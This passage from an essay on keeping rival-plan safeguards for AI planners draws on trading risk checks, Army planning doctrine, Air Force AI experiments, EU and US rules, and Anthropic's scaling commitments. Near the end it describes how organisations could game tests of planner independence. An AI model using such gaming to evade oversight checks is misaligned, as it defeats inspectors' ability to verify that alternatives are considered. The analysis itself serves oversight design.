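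Knight had a tool for monitoring its risk, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that the firm had not connected the tool to its order system. Exceeding the capital limit therefore did not stop any orders. Before the market opened, another system had sent staff 97 automated emails pointing to the error. The SEC notes that Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

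In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first case under the rule. It also accepted a censure and an independent consultant, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The fine was less than 3% of what the firm had lost. Knight bore nearly all of its trading loss, and three large retail brokers stopped sending it orders for a time. Yet the prospect of such losses had not led it to install a working limit. Making a firm pay for its mistakes may therefore not be enough to preserve a safeguard if its managers underestimate how likely a mistake is.

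Other firms also saved time on checks. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) is based on interviews with more than 30 technology vendors, traders, brokers and exchange staff. Most of the trading firms that had built their own systems ran fewer checks on some strategies than on others to reduce delay. This did not necessarily break the SEC's rule, which lets brokers adapt their checks to the business and doesn't apply directly to every trading firm. But some brokers relied entirely on the exchange's checks, which could miss errors. Two-thirds of the firms that traded with their own money, and every exchange, had seen at least one algorithm run out of control.

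### Why the check survived

The market access rule has nevertheless lasted. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) proposes abolishing another major trading rule, which stops exchanges from filling orders at a worse price than one displayed elsewhere. The proposal would leave the market access rule in place and remove only an exception to it that depends on the other rule.

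One reason is that the rule applies to every broker with access to US exchanges. Before 2010, some brokers refused to offer naked access because they thought it too dangerous, and the SEC worried that competition would force them to offer it anyway. Once every broker had to run checks, brokers no longer lost customers to competitors that skipped them. Firms seem to have wanted a common standard. People at every stage of trading told the Chicago Fed's researchers that they looked to regulators to define good practice and monitor whether others followed it. The earlier Chicago Fed paper warned that limits in one country might only drive traders to another, so the rule works best where traders have to use American exchanges.

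The check is also automatic, so engineers could make it faster. WatersTechnology's *NanoSpeed Launches CME-Certified Ultra-Fast FPGA* describes a later product that runs checks on specialised chips in under 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). That is about 2,000 times faster than the earlier average, though the 60-nanosecond figure comes from a vendor and the two may not cover the same checks. The rule gave vendors a reason to compete on checking speed. Before it, traders had saved time by not checking orders at all.

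Finally, regulators can inspect it. Brokers must keep written records of their controls. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the industry's own regulator, says they should also test these controls periodically as the basis for the chief executive's certificate. Testing is simple in principle, because an engineer can enter an order above the limit and see whether the system rejects it.

The part that survived was a check on a proposed action. The rule does not require a second algorithm or a person to propose a different trade. A computer can compare an order with a credit limit almost instantly because somebody chose the limit beforehand. Choosing between two investment strategies takes judgement, and an inspector would find it much harder to tell whether anyone had seriously considered the second. If AI planners follow the same pattern, critics that apply limits people have already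 set are the part of the safeguard most likely to survive a race.

### The Army's several courses of action

Armies have long asked for rival plans, even though no regulator governs both them and their opponents. Field Manual 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production* (2024), describes the US Army's current practice. After analysing its mission, a staff develops several courses of action, or broad plans for carrying it out. The officers then war-game each one, working through how the enemy might respond and what their own side would do next. They compare the results against criteria such as risk and speed, and the commander picks or modifies a plan before the staff writes detailed orders.

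Each course of action has to be feasible, acceptable, suitable and complete. It also has to be distinguishable, meaning that it differs significantly from the others. Two plans to cross the same bridge an hour apart would probably fail that test, while a plan to cross upstream would pass. The rule is also useful for AI proposers, which can produce a hundred versions of one idea. But an officer can technically meet the rule by preparing one serious plan and two that nobody would choose.

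Every hour a headquarters spends planning leaves its subordinate units less time to prepare. The Army's rule of thumb is that a headquarters should use no more than a third of the time available. If an attack is 12 hours away, the staff has about four hours to plan, and the units below it have eight hours to make their own plans, rehearse and move. Developing a third course of action may improve the plan but still make the attack worse, because the units have less time to prepare.

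When time is short, the commander can therefore take a larger part in the planning, shorten the war game or limit the number of options. The manual's quickest method, for when time is very limited, is for the commander to direct the staff to develop only one course of action. This removes the comparison of options, but the staff should still war-game the single plan to find its weaknesses, so the Army keeps some criticism even after it gives up rival proposals.

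A commander who takes this shortcut and directs a single option relies on experience, as fire commanders do when they act on the first workable idea. The commander also understands why the option seemed best and will answer for the result. If an AI system supplied the option and the commander approved it within seconds, the procedure would look the same, but the AI would have done the part that requires judgement.

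### AI-generated courses of action

In 2025 the US Air Force held three experiments in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to test how AI could help with this kind of planning. Software teams had about two weeks to build tools, which military operators then used on simulated problems. In the first round, average decision time fell sevenfold, according to Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*. The later rounds compared people and machines at producing options.

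| | People | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-2: options produced | 3 in about 16 minutes | 10 in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3: time taken | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| DASH-3: viable options | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

The DASH-2 task was to work out how to strike given targets with given aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the AI tools produced options 400 times faster than humans. But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said that some of the AI options would not have worked. It took expertise to notice the errors, such as choosing a sensor that did not suit the weather. The general blamed the two-week deadline and expected later tools to do better.

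The Air Force's own account is more positive: Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts could be right, because people make plenty of invalid plans too. In one case, 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%, so one flaw caused at least two-thirds of its bad recommendations. Because these errors were correlated, a commander who asked the tool for more options would have received more plans with the same mistake.

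DASH-3, held that September, included six teams from industry and one from the Air Force, working with American, Canadian and British operators. Its problems were broader and could involve cyber operations, refuelling and the suppression of air defences. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, the military's account, gives the figures in the table and describes the tools as up to 90% faster. (Going from 19 minutes to under one would be about 95% faster, so the two figures probably measure slightly different things.)

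The gap between 97% and 48% is large, but it is between the best of several tools and typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds that Air Force training does not usually cover the kind of scenario the experiment used. Trained staff would probably score higher than 48% on a familiar problem. Even so, the tools were 2025 prototypes, so it would be unwise to count on people keeping any advantage in producing technically sound options of this kind.

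A larger experiment in May 2026 again showed much faster decisions, according to early results in Host (2026), *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*. The programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, said the experiment supported the idea that people and machines together could give commanders many more viable options, although analysis of the data was still under way.

### Can people compare the options in the time saved?

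AI can now produce several rival options in less time than people need to write one plan. In DASH-2, people needed more than five minutes for each option, while the AI tools produced ten in eight seconds. Building the tools costs money, but once they exist, each extra option adds almost no delay. For problems like these, lack of staff time is largely no longer a reason to direct a single course of action.

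People still need time to read and compare the options. Suppose a commander who used to wait 16 minutes for three human plans gets AI plans in eight seconds and spends the rest of the 16 minutes comparing them. With three plans, the commander has over five minutes for each. With ten, this falls to about 95 seconds, which may be too little to notice that a sensor won't work in the rain. Two vendors in DASH-2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. With 300 plans, the commander would have about three seconds for each.

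*How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that the vendors' systems also ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent. Nobody would read all 300 plans, so the ranking makes the output usable. But if the commander looks only at the first plan, the other 299 go unread and the system is in effect a single trusted planner.

Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force researcher who worked on DASH, thinks AI will help battle managers consider more options faster, not replace them. She also predicts that people and machines working together will do better than either alone. That may be true, but speed and the share of valid plans don't measure it. To test it, an experiment would have to give some commanders one good AI plan and others several, allow both groups the same time, and compare how well their choices turned out. It could also include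 the planted-flaw test suggested for the flood council.

Options can serve as fallbacks even if nobody has fully compared them, as they did for the fast microcomputer firms. Ohlund describes exploring many courses of action and carrying out only some, so that others remain available as the situation changes.

The Air Force may also be building the software it needs to use independent proposers. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes government-owned software that runs competing companies' tools in one environment. It is meant to avoid dependence on one supplier, but it could also send the same problem to three vendors and show the commander the best plan from each. An automatic check could first remove plans that need too much fuel or use the wrong sensor, as a broker's system rejects an order above the limit. The commander would then have about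 five minutes to consider each of the three plans. Officers could write down their own first ideas in the roughly eight seconds before the AI plans appeared, or the software could hold the plans back for another minute to give them more time.

That minute is harder to protect in war than the 125 microseconds were in trading. The SEC could impose the same delay on every broker, but no authority can make an enemy's staff compare three plans, and nobody outside that staff could check whether it had. An enemy that acts on its first AI plan saves a few seconds of computing and all 16 minutes of comparison. For an attack planned for the next day, those minutes matter little, and a commander has good reason to use them because a bad plan would kill people on the commander's own side. If a missile will arrive in four minutes, the commander will have to direct one option, and any comparison of alternatives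 has to happen beforehand in exercises.

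## Whether laws and voluntary commitments can hold the safeguard in place

A government could require every company within its borders to use the safeguard, but none of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States requires users of AI to obtain rival plans. The closest provisions require people to check one system's output or require AI developers to disclose their safety practices.

### Legal duties to check AI

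The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include some AI used in hiring, credit and border control. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too heavily, override their output and stop them. If flood planning counted as high-risk, the council could reject an AI's plan for river walls. But the council still wouldn't learn about the farmland, because rejecting a plan doesn't produce another one. Specialists quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* say oversight also depends on whether the overseer has enough training and authority to question the system.

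The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as cameras that recognise people in a crowd. If a stadium's system matches a visitor's face to a list of banned fans, the stadium may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them would wrongly confirm a false match 10% of the time and they err independently, both do so 1% of the time. If they behave identically in half of all cases, the figure rises to 5.5%. The Act's introductory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Police, border and asylum authorities, which are probably among the main users of such systems, do not need the second person where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

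None of this applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original deadline for the listed uses was 2 August 2026, and the regulation that postponed it took effect only six days earlier, on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards before the duties began.

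US bank supervisors recommend a role much closer to an adversarial critic. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* calls for "effective challenge" of the statistical models banks use, for example, to predict loan losses. The challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed, which the AI reviewers in the research case studies lacked. The guidance also recommends that banks consider the risk that several models share assumptions or data, which is the problem of correlated errors.

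But this guidance is for older kinds of model, and banks don't have to follow it. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that three supervisors issued it in April 2026 to replace a framework from 2011. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it doesn't cover an AI planner. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from one of the three, supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though the Federal Reserve adds that they may still act against unsafe practices. The supervisors also expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and plan to ask banks how they use AI.

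The guidance lets a bank with an urgent need use a model before anyone has validated it, if the bank considers controls such as limits on the model's use. Under a similar rule, a freight company could claim an urgent need every time a bridge closed.

American state laws apply to AI developers, not to the councils and carriers that use their systems. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois's auditors will be outside critics of developers'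 safety practices, but none of the three laws requires a rival proposal. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic supports laws that make companies publish their practices but says transparency is no longer enough.

Three proposals in Congress go further in the same direction. Each would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). One, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Under any of the three regulatory proposals, a city could still take every plan from one approved system.

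### Anthropic's promises to slow down

No major company has publicly promised to use the whole safeguard, so the best evidence on voluntary restraint comes from developers that promised to slow their own work. In 2023 Anthropic said it would pause development if it could not adequately protect against the dangers of more capable models before they arrived. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, which became a basis for the laws in California, New York and Europe. A voluntary practice can therefore spread and then become law, even if the company that started it later weakens its own version.

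Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the reason is that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, but adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". In the race experiment, people took more risks after seeing an opponent take one, whereas Anthropic changed its policy because it expected rivals to be less careful. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive defended the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

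The change was smaller than it looked because, as Williams and Freund point out, earlier versions already had an escape clause. The original clause applied only in an extreme emergency, but from the second version on, Anthropic could lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had also doubted that the company would ever pause.

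Anthropic still promised to delay a dangerous model, but only while it believed it had "a significant lead", according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Only one company can be well ahead of all the others, so if every developer adopted the same wording, it would bind at most one of them, and none in a close race.

Williams and Freund report that Anthropic kept the protections it had already built, such as filters against helping people make biological weapons. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective protection at a similar cost. But it gave up expensive promises about the future. Similarly, a freight company may keep software that already compares three AI plans but drop a promise to consult drivers about every closed bridge.

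The old policy also discouraged honest reporting. If Anthropic declared that a model had reached the next danger level, it had to add costly protections or pause, so it had a reason to decide that the model had not reached that level. A law that required the safeguard only for high-stakes decisions would create the same temptation, because the council could avoid the safeguard by splitting its flood defences into ten contracts, each just below the threshold.

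Customers can also get from a rival what a careful company refuses to sell. When Anthropic refused to let its models be used in autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, the US Defense Department cut its use of them. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours, Axios reports, and Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts. Anthropic therefore lost one customer and attracted others, but the military still had a supplier.

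### A six-week delay that saved two or three days

In November 2026 Anthropic showed that a company in a close race can slow down alone. It announced that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day.

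The rise suggests investors expected little harm from the delay, but it is weak evidence. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, points out that an index was adding the shares at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy them. Anthropic had also told investors in October that it had delayed a training run by more than a month. The commentary's main complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one.

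The delay may have very little effect on how soon dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median estimate of two to three days from the AI Futures Project's model, but says this is probably slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continued while the training run waited.

That calculation can help reduce the delay the safeguard causes. Postponing one step delays the result only if the other steps can't continue without it. While residents spend three weeks in workshops writing flood plans, the council can survey the riverbed and test the ground, which almost any plan would require. If this work takes 18 days, the workshops delay the final decision by three days instead of 21.

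Anthropic also began waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to develop more capable ones. Lifland thinks this could matter more. If Anthropic kept doing this throughout a period of very rapid progress, it would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the same AI Futures Project model, so the two estimates are not independent.

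OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes are a good first step, but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic set similar conditions for a lasting pause, which would require the leading developers to take part and show credibly that they had slowed.

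### Why competitors cannot simply agree to wait

If every carrier promised to ask its drivers before choosing a route, none would lose customers by doing so. But American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a shared promise that makes all carriers answer customers more slowly could look like one. Good intentions are not a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down the society's rule against competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

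In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Public statements are much weaker evidence of a deal than a signed agreement, but the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to keep safety discussions between companies vague.

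For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, questioned antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable because an exemption for agreements on speed could also protect companies that wanted to keep a cheaper rival out of the market. Regulators could instead explain which discussions are safe, such as those in which companies share a method for testing whether planners omit options.

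A company can adopt the safeguard alone without this difficulty by buying plans from three competing AI makers. A government rule can require all carriers to do the same without any agreement between them. Antitrust law can also help, because a regulator that stops one AI maker from buying another preserves an independent proposer.

### How each instrument changes the calculation

Governments, insurers and professions could all make the safeguard easier to keep, but they would affect different parts of the break-even rule.

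| Instrument | Effect on the break-even rule | Easy way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Lowers *v*, since rivals must wait too, and adds a fine for skipping | Call the decision a minor one |
| Public procurement | The public pays *c* and accepts the delay | Sell one model under several names |
| Liability | Raises *s* | Keep no record of the alternatives |
| Insurance | Lowers the premium for companies that use the safeguard | Describe the safeguard to the insurer, then stop using it |
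| Professional norms | Add a loss of reputation to the cost of skipping | Sign without reading |

A mandate has the largest effect on the human part. If every carrier has to consult its drivers, the freight company no longer loses business to faster rivals, and its cost for the human part falls from $5,200 to $1,360. The human part is worth $1,500 to a company that bears 30% of the loss, so the company would now keep consulting its drivers out of self-interest.

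It would still be tempted to cheat. If it secretly skipped the drivers while everyone else waited, and gained as much business by being early as it used to lose by being late, it would save $5,200 and give up $1,500 of protection. It would gain $3,700 per decision. If inspectors examined one decision in a hundred and always recognised a violation, the fine would have to exceed $370,000 to deter cheating. If they recognised only half, it would have to exceed $740,000.

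Liability is weaker when speed matters this much. Even a company liable for the entire loss would drop the human part at $1,000 an hour. Liability also has little effect if the villagers rarely discover that a better route existed. If they discover it in one case in five, courts would have to multiply the damages by five to compensate.

Liability may even discourage companies from looking for alternatives. A carrier that read about a bypass but still sent its lorries past the school looks more careless than one that never heard of the bypass. Courts could correct this by treating the failure to seek alternatives as careless in itself. The blogger thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants an AI developer's liability to depend on whether it took reasonable care, and that he argues obeying a safety law should not excuse it. If courts applied the same test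 to carriers, a carrier could not defend itself merely by showing that it had collected three plans if those plans were nearly identical.

Insurance helps only if the premium depends on whether the company uses the safeguard. Suppose the freight company's share of the loss from a bad plan is $300,000, and a policy with a fixed premium pays 90% of it. The company then has only $30,000 at stake. The AI part of the safeguard costs $250 but is now worth only $150 to the company, so it would drop even that part. An insurer could reverse this incentive by charging less when it could verify that the safeguard was used. The insurer could also compare claims from many carriers, which would preserve some of the evidence a company loses when it stops asking its drivers.

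Insurers may prefer not to cover AI risks. An opinion article in American Banker cites a report that US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard policies left large gaps in cover. An insurer also pays only for harm that leads to a claim, so it has no reason to reward a council for finding the farmland if nobody would have sued had the council missed it.

Public procurement suits the flood council best. The extra plans cost almost nothing compared with a £200 million wall, and the council won't lose residents to a rival city by spending three weeks on workshops. It can require in its contracts that each vendor name its underlying model and that the critic come from a different maker. Public contracts also give smaller AI makers income, which helps keep independent proposers in business. Procurement rules don't affect private carriers unless they work for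 the government.

Professional norms can work without laws if skilled people are scarce. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. The blogger thezvi suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in. Even so, a city would find it hard to proceed if its senior engineers refused to sign any flood plan without a written alternative.

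### Tests for real diversity

Every law or voluntary commitment except a pure liability rule requires someone to judge whether the proposers really differ or differ only in name. An inspector can quickly check which model each proposer uses, but a company could pass that check with three models from different makers whose proposals all leave out the farmland.

A better test counts how often the proposers overlook the same good option. The inspector could give two of them 100 old cases in which experts have since identified a good option. If each misses that option 30% of the time and they err independently, both should miss it in about nine cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both should miss it in about 22. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. With only 20 cases, the expected numbers would be about two and four, which are too close to distinguish independent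 proposers from correlated ones. No city has 100 old flood plans, so a national body would have to collect them and keep them secret to prevent vendors from training their systems on the answers.

The inspector should judge vendors by how often both planners miss the good option, not by the correlation alone, because a vendor could lower the correlation by making its planner worse in unusual ways. If the second planner missed the good option 80% of the time, independently of the first, the correlation would be zero, but both would miss it in 24 cases out of 100, more than the 22 for the two correlated planners.

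Records of past choices can show whether anyone uses the alternatives. The inspector could count how often the organisation chose a rival plan or a human one, or changed the leading plan because of one. A low count doesn't prove neglect, since good planners often agree. But if the alternatives changed one decision in 20, the chance of seeing no change in 59 decisions would be less than 5%. A carrier makes that many decisions within months. A council may take decades, so it also needs the planted-omission test.

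Software records can show some things that interviews can't, such as whether drivers saved their routes before the AI plans appeared and how long the manager kept each alternative open. A manager who approved the first plan after 20 seconds did not compare three plans. To test the critics, the inspector could plant 20 serious flaws and count how many led to a changed or withdrawn plan. This would measure the kind of power bank supervisors mean when they describe effective challenge.

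Companies would learn to score well on all of these measures. A carrier, for example, could choose a rival's route whenever two routes were equally good, and so improve its record without reading the alternatives when the choice mattered. Inspectors could make this harder by choosing the cases themselves and changing the tests without notice. A similar problem arises with a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist to set common limits on models, based partly on how well they predict text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue that a numerical limit is harder to game than a written case for safety, but that companies could still game it.

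### The case against requiring it

A broad mandate would waste money on small decisions. Suppose a wrong route for one parcel van causes a loss of $5,000, and the full safeguard lowers its probability from 2% to 1%. The safeguard saves society $50 on average and costs the company $450, not counting the delay. A threshold based on the stakes would exempt the van, but it would also give companies a reason to split up large decisions or understate their stakes. Random checks below the threshold would weaken that incentive, but some of the effort would be wasted on small decisions like the van's route.

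Opponents also argue that rivals abroad would gain, though this objection may be weaker for AI developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six to seven months behind the US and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not learn from American models. If American companies delayed their releases, Chinese ones would have less to copy, so the lead might change very little. But a foreign firm that sells plans doesn't need to copy a slower competitor's consultation with drivers, so it would keep its full speed advantage. A rule that covers decisions made in a country, whoever wrote the plan, avoids much of this problem. Every carrier on the same roads would have to follow the rule, and a flood council has no foreign competitor.

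A greater danger is that companies will comply only on paper. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to meet its legal duties under SB 53, alongside its main safety policy. Thezvi takes this as a sign that companies will give regulators one document and follow another. Anthropic says that its policy covers only the most serious risks and that laws have their own definitions, which is a fair reason for two documents. A carrier would have less excuse if its compliance officer collected three AI plans after the lorries had left, when the plans could no longer affect the decision.

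Lawmakers would also have to define "independent proposer" while the technology is changing. The EU postponed its oversight rules partly because standards were not ready, and US bank supervisors did not cover generative AI because it was too new. A law requiring three models might remain in force after one company had come to supply the important parts of all three.

The same money might also prevent more harm if spent elsewhere. Boeing concentrated on checking one program because it believed most errors came from the requirements. A council with £50,000 could pay for residents' workshops and extra planners, or for better measurements of the river, which would improve every plan, including the single planner's. If poor data cause most bad flood plans, the measurements are the better purchase.

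A regulator could therefore set a required result and leave the method open, as US nuclear policy now does for some backups. Inspectors might remove options from the list an organisation is considering and require its planning process to restore nine out of ten, whether it used three proposers, one excellent planner or a group of residents. This would allow cheaper forms of the safeguard and make the test harder to pass with copies that contribute nothing. But inspectors can remove only options they already know about. An organisation could train one planner on the kinds of option that inspectors usually remove, and a high score would then be weak evidence that the planner could find options that neither it nor the inspectors had considered.
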